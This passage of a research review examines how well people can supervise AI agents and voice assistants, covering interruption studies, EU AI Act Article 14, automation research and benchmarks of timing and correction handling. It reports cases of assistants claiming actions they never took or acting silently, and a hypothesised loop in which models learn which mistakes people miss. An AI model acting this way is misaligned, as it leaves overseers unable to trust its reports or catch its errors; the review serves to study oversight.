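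Delaying a comment on a research paper by a minute does little harm, and the same is usually true of an email that needs approval. But if the email is sent automatically after a five-second veto window, a person who responded at the pace of these meetings would be too late more than half the time. People in conversation can't be expected to stop being polite to each other whenever software starts a countdown, so a veto window that is long enough for somebody working alone may be too short in a meeting.

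The ratings may also understate how obtrusive asking is, because the 23 participants rated how it felt when Jarvis asked somebody else. The leader who gave permission was the same member of the research team in every session, and also planted the factual errors for Jarvis to catch. The participants didn't have to notice the hand, decide whether the interruption was worthwhile and find the moment to allow it, which is the part of approval that takes attention.

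Jarvis also gave people some help with judging its claims by displaying the page and sentence behind them in the third part of each meeting. People's rating of their ability to check an answer's origin rose from 2.26 to 4.65, and the number who said they had looked at the source rose from 8 to 18. The fixed order again weakens the comparison of ratings, but it is less likely to explain why more people reported looking at the source. Trust rose by about as much as the ability to check. That was harmless here because Jarvis was nearly always right, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed its errors if it had made more of them.

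### From lost attention to lost control

These experiments support the claim that even short interruptions make people lose their place, and that the same interruption does less damage at a breakpoint or at a time the person chooses. Interrupted people would plausibly also miss more of an assistant's wrong actions, since checking is itself a task that an interruption can disrupt, but none of these experiments counted how many wrong actions people caught.

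Little was at stake in these experiments. Most of the assistants only spoke or showed a message. Codellaborator edited code and the puzzle assistant moved cars, but the students could revert an edit, and a bad move cost a few cents. People may tolerate an interruption more readily when it concerns a payment, or they may become so anxious about missing an interruption that they never settle into their own work. Small samples make it hard to tell such reactions apart. Sessions of an hour or two are also too short for approval fatigue to develop fully, although students using Codellaborator were already ignoring or missing a third of its offers.

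Researchers could directly test how interruptions affect oversight by giving people demanding work of their own while an assistant acts for them. A known share of the assistant's actions would be wrong, and people would have a fixed deadline for stopping each one. The researchers could then vary when the assistant speaks and count both the wrong actions people stop and the errors in their own work. Immediate announcements might help people stop one wrong email but make them overlook the next, so the researchers would need to count over the whole session to see which effect is larger.

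## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The European Union's AI Act is based on the assumption that people can supervise AI if companies give them the means. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

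This list covers all four parts of effective control: noticing, judging, intervening and restoring. But Article 14 only requires companies to make these possible, and doesn't require anyone to check how often people succeed. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

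### Which assistants Article 14 covers

Two groups of AI systems count as high-risk: those in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and those intended for certain uses in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and justice. The rules were due to apply to the second group from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

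It is unclear whether everyday assistants will count as high-risk under EU law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while a personal assistant that drafts email and books travel mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, even if both run on the same model.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could put many more assistants in the high-risk class. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if the company presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the company's advertising promotes such uses. A voice assistant marketed for all kinds of office work could therefore fall under Article 14 because an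 employer might use it to rank applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. A company also can't avoid the high-risk class by leaving the last decision to a person because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 suits agents even where it applies. In their view, it rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. Automatic shutdown works only if engineers can specify its triggers in advance, and rollback works only if there is a safe state to return to. They also find a gap in the duties the Act imposes. A system's provider must build in oversight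 measures or specify them for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must appoint competent overseers, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to implement the other measures.

If both organisations did everything Article 14 requires, the overseer would be competent and have a working stop button. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators support that warning.

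### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching is hard because people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is hard because people lose skills they don't practise, and someone who has only been watching may not know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in well ahead of their shifts to get a feel for the process before they had to control it.

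Better automation leaves people less prepared to handle its failures. As failures become rarer, operators get less practice, and the failures that remain tend to be ones the engineers didn't foresee. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how people make decisions after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip, and most had an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. Each participant worked at one of five levels of control: no help, advice from the system, a system that acted only with their consent, a system that acted unless they vetoed it, or full automation. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

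After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without help. They had taken in the facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. This loss of understanding was smaller at the levels of automation where people still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

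This gives some support to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that live interaction keeps people involved, but only when people make decisions during the interaction. An assistant could narrate each step aloud while the listener stays passive. The listener might be able to repeat that the assistant attached the summary without realising that the summary contains figures Dana shouldn't see.

### Pilots who gave their consent

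*Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested an arrangement in which a person must approve each of the automation's decisions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. The automation proposed how to carry out each instruction and needed the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a conflict: either the instruction itself had incompatible goals, or the instruction was sound but the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

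Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it if the automation did more than they expected. A display that showed some pilots what the automation would do next didn't help them detect conflicts.

An assistant that asks "Shall I send Dana the summary?" can create the same problem. The person compares the question with what they want and says yes. If the assistant also gives Dana access to the whole folder so that a link will work, the person can't tell from the question. Approval protects people against actions they can recognise as wrong from the request, and a short spoken request omits most details. A longer request would take more time to hear, and Olson and Sarter's display suggests people might overlook the extra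 details anyway.

### Drivers who had to take over

Research on automated driving measures how quickly people intervene. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration warned them, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another task that occupied their eyes.

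These takeover times are weak support for a five-second veto window, even though their average is close to the three seconds assumed in the time budget for live assistants. In most of the experiments, the car detected that it needed help and alerted the driver, so the times don't include noticing a problem. An assistant that confuses the draft with the summary gives no such alert, so the person has to notice the error first. A driver who has put their hands on the wheel may also still be working out what is happening on the road.

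### How far cockpits and cars resemble an assistant

A shared screen resembles a cockpit more than a spoken conversation does, because the person can look back at a document or a list of open tasks, as a pilot can look back at an instrument. Someone who misses what the assistant says aloud has to ask again or rely on a transcript that may be inaccurate.

Taking over from an assistant can be harder than taking over from an automated car, because the person may not know what the assistant has already done. But the first response is simpler, because stopping the assistant is safe for almost any doubtful email, while a driver on a motorway may have to choose between braking and steering.

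The pilots missed conflicts even though they were trained, were flying a familiar type of aircraft and had procedures to follow. Untrained users would probably do no better on problems that subtle. However, many of an assistant's mistakes are more obvious. For example, recognising a wrong name in the address line takes no expertise.

Assistants also fail more often than autopilots do. Frequent mistakes can keep people alert, so Bainbridge's irony may affect today's users less than it affects pilots. It should affect users more as assistants improve and people go weeks without seeing an error. For these reasons, the older experiments are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it will fail with AI agents.

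### Supervising three tasks at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that measured this with Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an AI agent that works in a web browser and on files. People can edit its plan, watch the browser live, take over at any time and approve actions that can't be reversed. It lists its steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

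In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. All were familiar with AI agents, but none had used this one.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

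Many of the errors were small and plausible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

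Participants wanted to leave the agent alone because it was slow, but then found it hard to catch up. One said that if they didn't check a step immediately, it was difficult to go back. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but let it continue. One saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website and decided to "just trust it".

A faster assistant would give people one less reason to look away, but it would also produce the log faster. The study can't show which effect is larger, but it found that people with a live view, a takeover button and approval requests can still end up with wrong results.

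### Checking a finished answer

The other two studies gave people an easier job, since the agent had already finished and they only had to decide whether its answer was right. In one, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, though an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price.

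For the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per answer.

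The published averages make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people caught.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
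| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People spent almost four minutes on each answer and caught just over half of the errors. The new interface raised overall accuracy from 73 to 77 percent, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers. They also seemed to catch errors about 40 seconds sooner, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance.

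The change in confidence is more worrying for oversight. With the ordinary log, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. This result rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers in each condition and is barely statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that the interface showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met.

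These figures affect the earlier calculation of how much undo protects people. In the calendar example, an assistant could add an entry at a probability of 0.20 if the person caught every mistake, but it should wait for 0.66 if they catch 13 out of 24. Even that may be too low for everyday use, because the participants knew they were supposed to look for errors and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make such an effort in daily life. The threshold could also be too high, because the researchers chose questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot, and a misplaced calendar entry is easier to spot.

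Better agents won't make this kind of review unnecessary, because people's standards change as they work, in ways they can't write into the instructions beforehand. In the first study, some participants added items to their order after seeing the menu. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six was good enough.

### Correcting an agent while it works

People can improve the result considerably by joining in during the task. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a browser agent that suggests each next step and lets the person pause it, reject the step or do something else. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95 percent of tasks, and the people carried out only 15 percent of the steps. This is encouraging for supervision with a low workload, but the agent proposed its steps one at a time and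 people could stop it before it acted. An assistant that works in 200-millisecond micro-turns can't give people that chance for every action.

Involving people earlier is less reliable. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during execution. However, plausible plans could mislead people, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't give them an appropriate level of trust. This resembles the result with the pilots, in that people recognise a sensible goal more easily than a flaw in how the machine will pursue it.

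Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that communication errors occurred in 65 percent of cases with real users in *Collaborative Gym*, a test environment for people and agents working together.

These studies measured results, trust and communication, but not whether people stopped a wrong action before a deadline. The driving experiments did include a deadline, but they used an alarm to alert participants.

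### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give the most pessimistic account of these problems. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people fail to catch errors on a given day and also gradually lose the ability to catch them.

Their argument begins with how much work agents create for users. A user has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, check results and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh. When a serious error occurs, they are tired, poorly informed and out of practice.

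Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers count approvals as evidence of success, a tired person's quick "yes" rewards the model for its last proposal. Training could then favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would encourage even quicker approvals, without any developer intending it. A model might also learn which mistakes people tend to miss.

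#### Evidence and inference

The paper is a position paper and contains no new experiments. There is good evidence, including the studies with Magentic-UI, for the claim that current products support oversight poorly. There is also good evidence for the claim that people rely too much on automated advice.

The evidence that AI use erodes skills is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced vigilance, accounts from users who struggle to stay attentive, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity. The essay writers were handing over work, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well somebody catches errors. Users' accounts show that supervising can be tedious, but how attentive people feel may not match how well they perform.

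Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that overseeing agents wears down the ability to oversee. To show this, researchers would have to test people's error detection before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with people who did the tasks themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. Endsley and Kiris found a loss within a single session, which suggests that people had lost track of the situation, not that they had lost a skill. People who lose track can recover by catching up, but recovering a lost skill takes practice.

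The training loop is also a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. In the last Magentic-UI study, the new interface raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. The loop could start this way, because a developer who measured only confidence would have considered the interface an improvement.

#### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and psychology and add a few of their own. They want developers and employers to use several of them together. The last column of the table shows how the remedies apply to a live personal assistant.

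| Kind of remedy | Example | With a live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own decision before they see the agent's | The person names the file before the assistant suggests one |
| Choosing what people decide | The agent presents related actions together for review | The person checks the calendar entry, deposit and message at one breakpoint |
| Monitoring the overseer | Planted errors test whether people are still checking | The assistant proposes a wrong email that the program would never send |
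| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | The person answers some emails alone |
| Workload | Breaks and rotation | The assistant suggests a pause after many approvals |
| Role design | The overseer doesn't benefit from approving | Rarely possible, since the user wants the task done |

Planted errors would be especially useful because they measure how many mistakes a person catches. The undo calculation depends on that number, and ordinary use doesn't reveal it. But planted errors would also annoy people and take attention away from real errors. In a workplace, such monitoring is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the results to judge staff.

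Most of these remedies assume an organisation that can train people, schedule breaks and assign a second reviewer. Somebody who uses an assistant at home has no such organisation, so the remaining remedies are mostly product features, several of which interrupt the user on purpose. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

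#### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, so people must follow its whole plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply gives a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it isn't evidence that people won't adapt. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected to learn over time where the agent was weak and what to check, but a one-hour session gave them little chance to do so.

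Mitchell and colleagues dispute another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but say that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can settle a person's opinion too early. The evidence favours them, since neither the pilots' extra display nor the new interface for Magentic-UI helped people catch more errors. But these were only two designs, and the list of assumptions did help some people find mistakes.

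The last objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated AI that reliable, and that developers align models partly by training them on people's ratings. If people rate agreeable and confident answers highly without checking them, the training will reproduce their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore compare approvals with independent measures of how well people are checking. Even a perfectly obedient agent would need some supervision, because it can't know in advance that a person will change their mind, for example when they see a menu.

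## Tests of whether assistants time, stop and revise their actions well

People who supervise an assistant miss many of its errors, so the assistant needs to behave well without their help. It should speak at a useful moment, adjust when corrected and ask before it makes a mistake. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can test many models in the same situation, but the people in it are usually recordings or simulations.

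### Choosing the moment

Thinking Machines Lab wrote two tests for its own interaction model. In TimeSpeak, a person asks the model to speak at set times, for example to remind them to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, the model must respond to cues in the person's speech, for example by supplying the right word whenever they slip into another language. A language model grades each item and gives credit only if the response has the expected meaning and falls within the item's time window. In May 2026 the company's model scored 64.7 percent on TimeSpeak and 81.7 percent on CueSpeak, according to *Native Interaction Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 4.3 and 2.9 percent.

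Much of this gap comes from the design of the models. A full score on CueSpeak requires talking while the person talks, which a turn-based model can't do. OpenAI's full-duplex model, GPT-Live, came out two months later, so these scores don't cover it. In both tests, the person also tells the model in advance when to speak, so the scores measure how well a model follows a standing instruction, such as "warn me before you send anything", not whether it can tell by itself when a remark would help.

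In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called PITCH to test how well models judge when to post a message in a group chat. Groups of two to four people chatted by text about a trip, an event or a research question. Afterwards they wrote factual messages, such as train times, that an assistant could usefully have contributed. Group members then marked the best turn for each message and the range of turns in which they would have accepted it. The 89 participants produced 384 such messages. The models received each message already written and only had to decide when to post it.

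| Who chose the moment | Somebody's best turn | Within somebody's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The live models posted 46.4 percent of messages before anyone's acceptable range began, and only 1.0 percent after everyone's had ended. They may have posted early because they rarely considered waiting. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given in 4,349 cases. In about 93 percent, the only reason was that the message fitted the current topic, and the models considered waiting in only about six cases. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it required the models to decide at every turn whether to post the message now and didn't mention that a later turn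 might be better.

Small error rates add up over a stream of decisions. If the right moment to speak comes after 25 turns, a model that wrongly speaks on 2.5 percent of turns will speak too early 47 percent of the time, assuming independent errors.

People also found the live task hard. The lay people, who earned a bonus for good placements, were too early 39.7 percent of the time. Their small lead over the average model is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of their placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, chose a turn that at least one person judged best for 32.8 percent of messages, well above the lay people's score. The difference between live decisions and hindsight is clearer, and it means that a developer who tests an assistant on complete transcripts will greatly overestimate how well it times messages live.

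#### When help comes too late

A badly timed message in a group chat does little harm, but a warning about a physical task soon becomes useless. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, used recordings of human instructors who watched somebody's work through a head-mounted camera and guided them by voice. For each unprompted remark, the researchers marked three times: when the first signs of a need appeared (*t*<sub>early</sub>), when there was enough evidence to act on (*t*<sub>evid</sub>) and when help would have come too late (*t*<sub>latest</sub>). A correct remark at time *t* then scores

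1 − 0.7 · ((*t*<sub>evid</sub> − *t*)/(*t*<sub>evid</sub> − *t*<sub>early</sub>))² before *t*<sub>evid</sub>, and

√cos(π(*t* − *t*<sub>evid</sub>)/(2(*t*<sub>latest</sub> − *t*<sub>evid</sub>))) from then until *t*<sub>latest</sub>.

It scores zero outside this period. For example, someone making coffee might reach for the salt after 10 seconds, pick it up after 14 and pour it in after 24.

| Time of the warning | 10 s | 12 s | 14 s | 19 s | 23 s | 24 s |
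|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve to three researchers' ratings of how appropriate different moments would be. The curve allows for short delays, so it is a fairer test than comparing an assistant's timing with the exact second a human spoke.

Even so, the best AI systems averaged only 0.06 on necessary unprompted remarks in each of two sets of recordings, which is low even without the human comparison. The human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88, but the comparison favors them because the researchers derived the scoring periods from the instructors' own remarks. An assistant could also have helped at moments when the instructor stayed silent.

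To test whether poor timing explained the low score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, Zhao and colleagues told the model exactly when to speak. On one set of recordings, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.26, and to 0.35 when they also told it what had just happened. Timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model often failed to give the right guidance even at the right moment.

An assistant can also speak at more of the right moments by talking constantly. Zhao and colleagues built an assistant that looks for specific evidence before it speaks. When they let its language model decide directly whether to speak, its score for unprompted help rose from 0.05 to 0.12. But it made 15 unprompted remarks a minute, of which only 2 percent were correct and well timed, and it talked over 75 percent of the user's speech. A developer who measured only how often the assistant gave necessary help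 would have preferred this version.

The recordings also show that people often don't need help at a breakpoint, such as the end of a step, although that may be a good time to interrupt them. Only 13 percent of completed steps called for a remark when people had read the recipe beforehand, compared with 66 percent when they depended on the instructor.

### Taking in a correction

When the person interrupts, the assistant has to change what it is doing as well as what it is saying. In April 2026, *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues) tested this with six models and 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. About 60 percent of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, revised a mistaken one or retracted an unnecessary one. The strongest and weakest models had the following success rates, calculated from the published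 counts.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5, without the message | Claude Opus 4.5, with it | Mistral Large 3, without the message | Mistral Large 3, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Both models made some use of the new information, but even Claude Opus 4.5 failed almost half of the tasks. The comparison runs never received the change, so they don't show how often the models would have succeeded if they had known the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard for them even then.

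An agent can accept a correction and still act on the old request. In one case, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point and requested the route when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. The successful run was the one where it changed the form, had the site recalculate the route and then answered. A reply such as "OK, from Randyland" is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, and the person needs to see the form or the result.

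Zou and colleagues conclude that agents often keep acting on stale assumptions, and that weaker models do worse when a change comes late. The second conclusion is doubtful because their table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical scores on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

#### A correction in mid-sentence

In these web tasks, the user's message always arrived between two actions, but in speech a correction can arrive while the assistant is preparing a tool call or after the call has run. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recordings of people who hesitated, paused and corrected themselves. The systems had to call simulated tools for tasks such as booking flights and changing payment settings.

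In one recording, the speaker asks about flights to Rome on 1 June, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Four of the systems handled the request as follows, with times measured from when the speaker finished.

- **Gemini Live 3.1** called its first tool 2.27 seconds before the end and searched for flights to Rome. It answered 2.56 seconds after the end without having corrected the destination.
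- **Ultravox** called its first tool 0.18 seconds before the end and used the right destination. However, it had already interrupted the speaker with a remark about updating a passport number.
- **GPT-Realtime** waited 2.55 seconds after the end, searched for Milan on 3 June and answered after 4.40 seconds.
- **A conventional chain** of separate speech recognition, language and speech models waited 1.79 seconds and still searched for Rome, because the speech recogniser had finalised the first destination before the correction arrived.

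GPT-Realtime's correct answer came 1.84 seconds later than Gemini's wrong one. An early search for Rome does no harm if the assistant then searches for Milan, but an early purchase could have left the speaker with two tickets. Delaying consequential tool calls would prevent this, but the conventional chain's results show that waiting helps only if the assistant also revises its understanding of the request.

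The same problem appears across the recordings.

| System, April 2026 | All tasks completed | Self-corrections handled | Tool called before the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 17% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23% |
| Conventional chain | 45% | 18% | not given |

Among the five systems that process speech directly, the one that called tools early least often handled the most self-corrections, and the one that called them early most often handled the fewest. This pattern is only suggestive because, judging by their values, the self-correction scores are based on just 17 recordings, each worth about 6 points.

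Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 recordings, but it still called tools in 86 percent of those cases. This is worse for oversight than not responding at all, because a person who hears nothing will probably assume that nothing has happened, and may repeat the request and cause the action to run twice.

Newer models have done better on the benchmark overall. In May 2026 Thinking Machines Lab reported that its system completed 68 percent of the tasks with help from its background model, compared with 58 percent for GPT-Realtime-2 on its highest reasoning setting. Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, calls the lead slight and suspects that the background model was an easy way to raise such scores. The lead was slight in the quality of spoken answers, at 82.8 to 81.0 percent, but larger in completed tasks. Even that ten-point lead is uncertain, because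 the test used 100 recordings and the lab's scores for two older systems were five or six points below those that Lin and colleagues published. The lab did not publish separate results for self-corrections.

The speech is recorded, so the speaker can't react to the assistant. A real customer who heard "flights to Rome" would probably object, giving the assistant a second chance. The benchmark therefore measures how often people would have to correct an assistant twice, but not how often they would end up with the wrong ticket.

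#### Yielding to the right sounds

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with simulated callers who can respond. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the customer in each of 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging a product. Under realistic conditions, the caller may have an accent, be on a noisy line, cough or talk to somebody else in the room.

OpenAI's text model GPT-5 completed 85 percent of these tasks in writing. Voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026 completed 31 to 51 percent with clear speech and 26 to 38 percent under realistic conditions. Two reviewers examined 91 failures and attributed 77 to the assistant rather than the simulated caller. In one of these, the assistant said "I've updated your shipping address" although it hadn't called any tool, which would give a caller no reason to intervene.

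An assistant should stop when the caller interrupts it but keep talking through a cough, an "mm-hm" or a remark to somebody else. None of the models did both well. OpenAI's model reliably answered callers and stopped when they interrupted, but it ignored only 6 percent of the sounds it should have. xAI's ignored 57 percent of them but interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. Google's ignored 54 percent but often failed to respond to the caller at all. In one conversation, Google's assistant stopped mid-sentence to reply "Sure, take your time" when the caller said "Give me a moment" to somebody else.

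An assistant that can't tell whom a remark is for might take a "yes" meant for a colleague as permission to send an email, which is a good reason to show approval requests on a screen.

FD-bench v1.5, an earlier version of the benchmark by Lin and others, tests how a model handles interruptions, sounds of agreement, remarks to other people and background speech. By May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had reported a score of 77.8 for its own model, compared with 54.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 46.8 for GPT-Realtime-2. The other two were run on their lowest reasoning settings.

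People may also have less control over an assistant if they speak with an accent. On the shopping tasks in τ-Voice, adding accents reduced the success rate of xAI's model from 48 to 30 percent but hardly affected Google's. Ray and colleagues caution that synthetic accents give only an indication of how real accents would affect the results. Their simulated callers also have perfect memories and more patience than real ones, so real callers might notice fewer errors or give up sooner.

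### Knowing when to ask

Many corrections would be unnecessary if the assistant asked a question at the right time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the answer loses its value. They took 84 task descriptions, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of actions. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows results for short tasks in which agents use online tools.

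| Missing information | Never supplied | From the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |

Agents succeeded twice as often when they knew the goal from the start. Learning the goal after 10 percent of their actions preserved almost all of this gain, but learning it after 30 percent preserved only a quarter. An agent that needs 30 actions to write a report should therefore ask what the report is for within the first three.

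The evidence for other kinds of information is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On these tasks, information about data raised success by 13 points when it came after 10 percent of the actions but by only 3 points after 30 percent, although Gulati and colleagues write that it keeps its value until about halfway through a task. In programming tasks with a missing rule, agents that learned the rule after 90 percent of the actions succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those that never learned it. This conflicts with the paper's claim that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none. Some of the results rest on as few as five combinations of task and model.

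The answers lost value because the agents kept working on a wrong assumption in the meantime. An assistant that needs to know the goal could instead hold its question until the person reaches a breakpoint, and until then either pause or do only the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. The person would get the result later, but the answer would still be useful. The experiment didn't test this or measure the disruption that a question causes.

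Models from late 2025 rarely asked questions in time on their own. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the session, respectively, which was too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

#### Predicting when people step in

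An assistant could also learn from the moments when people intervene without being asked. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a collection of 400 tasks that 20 people carried out with the browser agent CowPilot. People stepped in to correct errors, to help with difficult web pages and to express preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some, for example, specified a brand of toothpaste only after they saw what the agent was choosing. Others took over to prevent a mistake that they couldn't have undone.

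Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups.

| Group | How often they step in | When | Do they hand control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | Not a defining feature |
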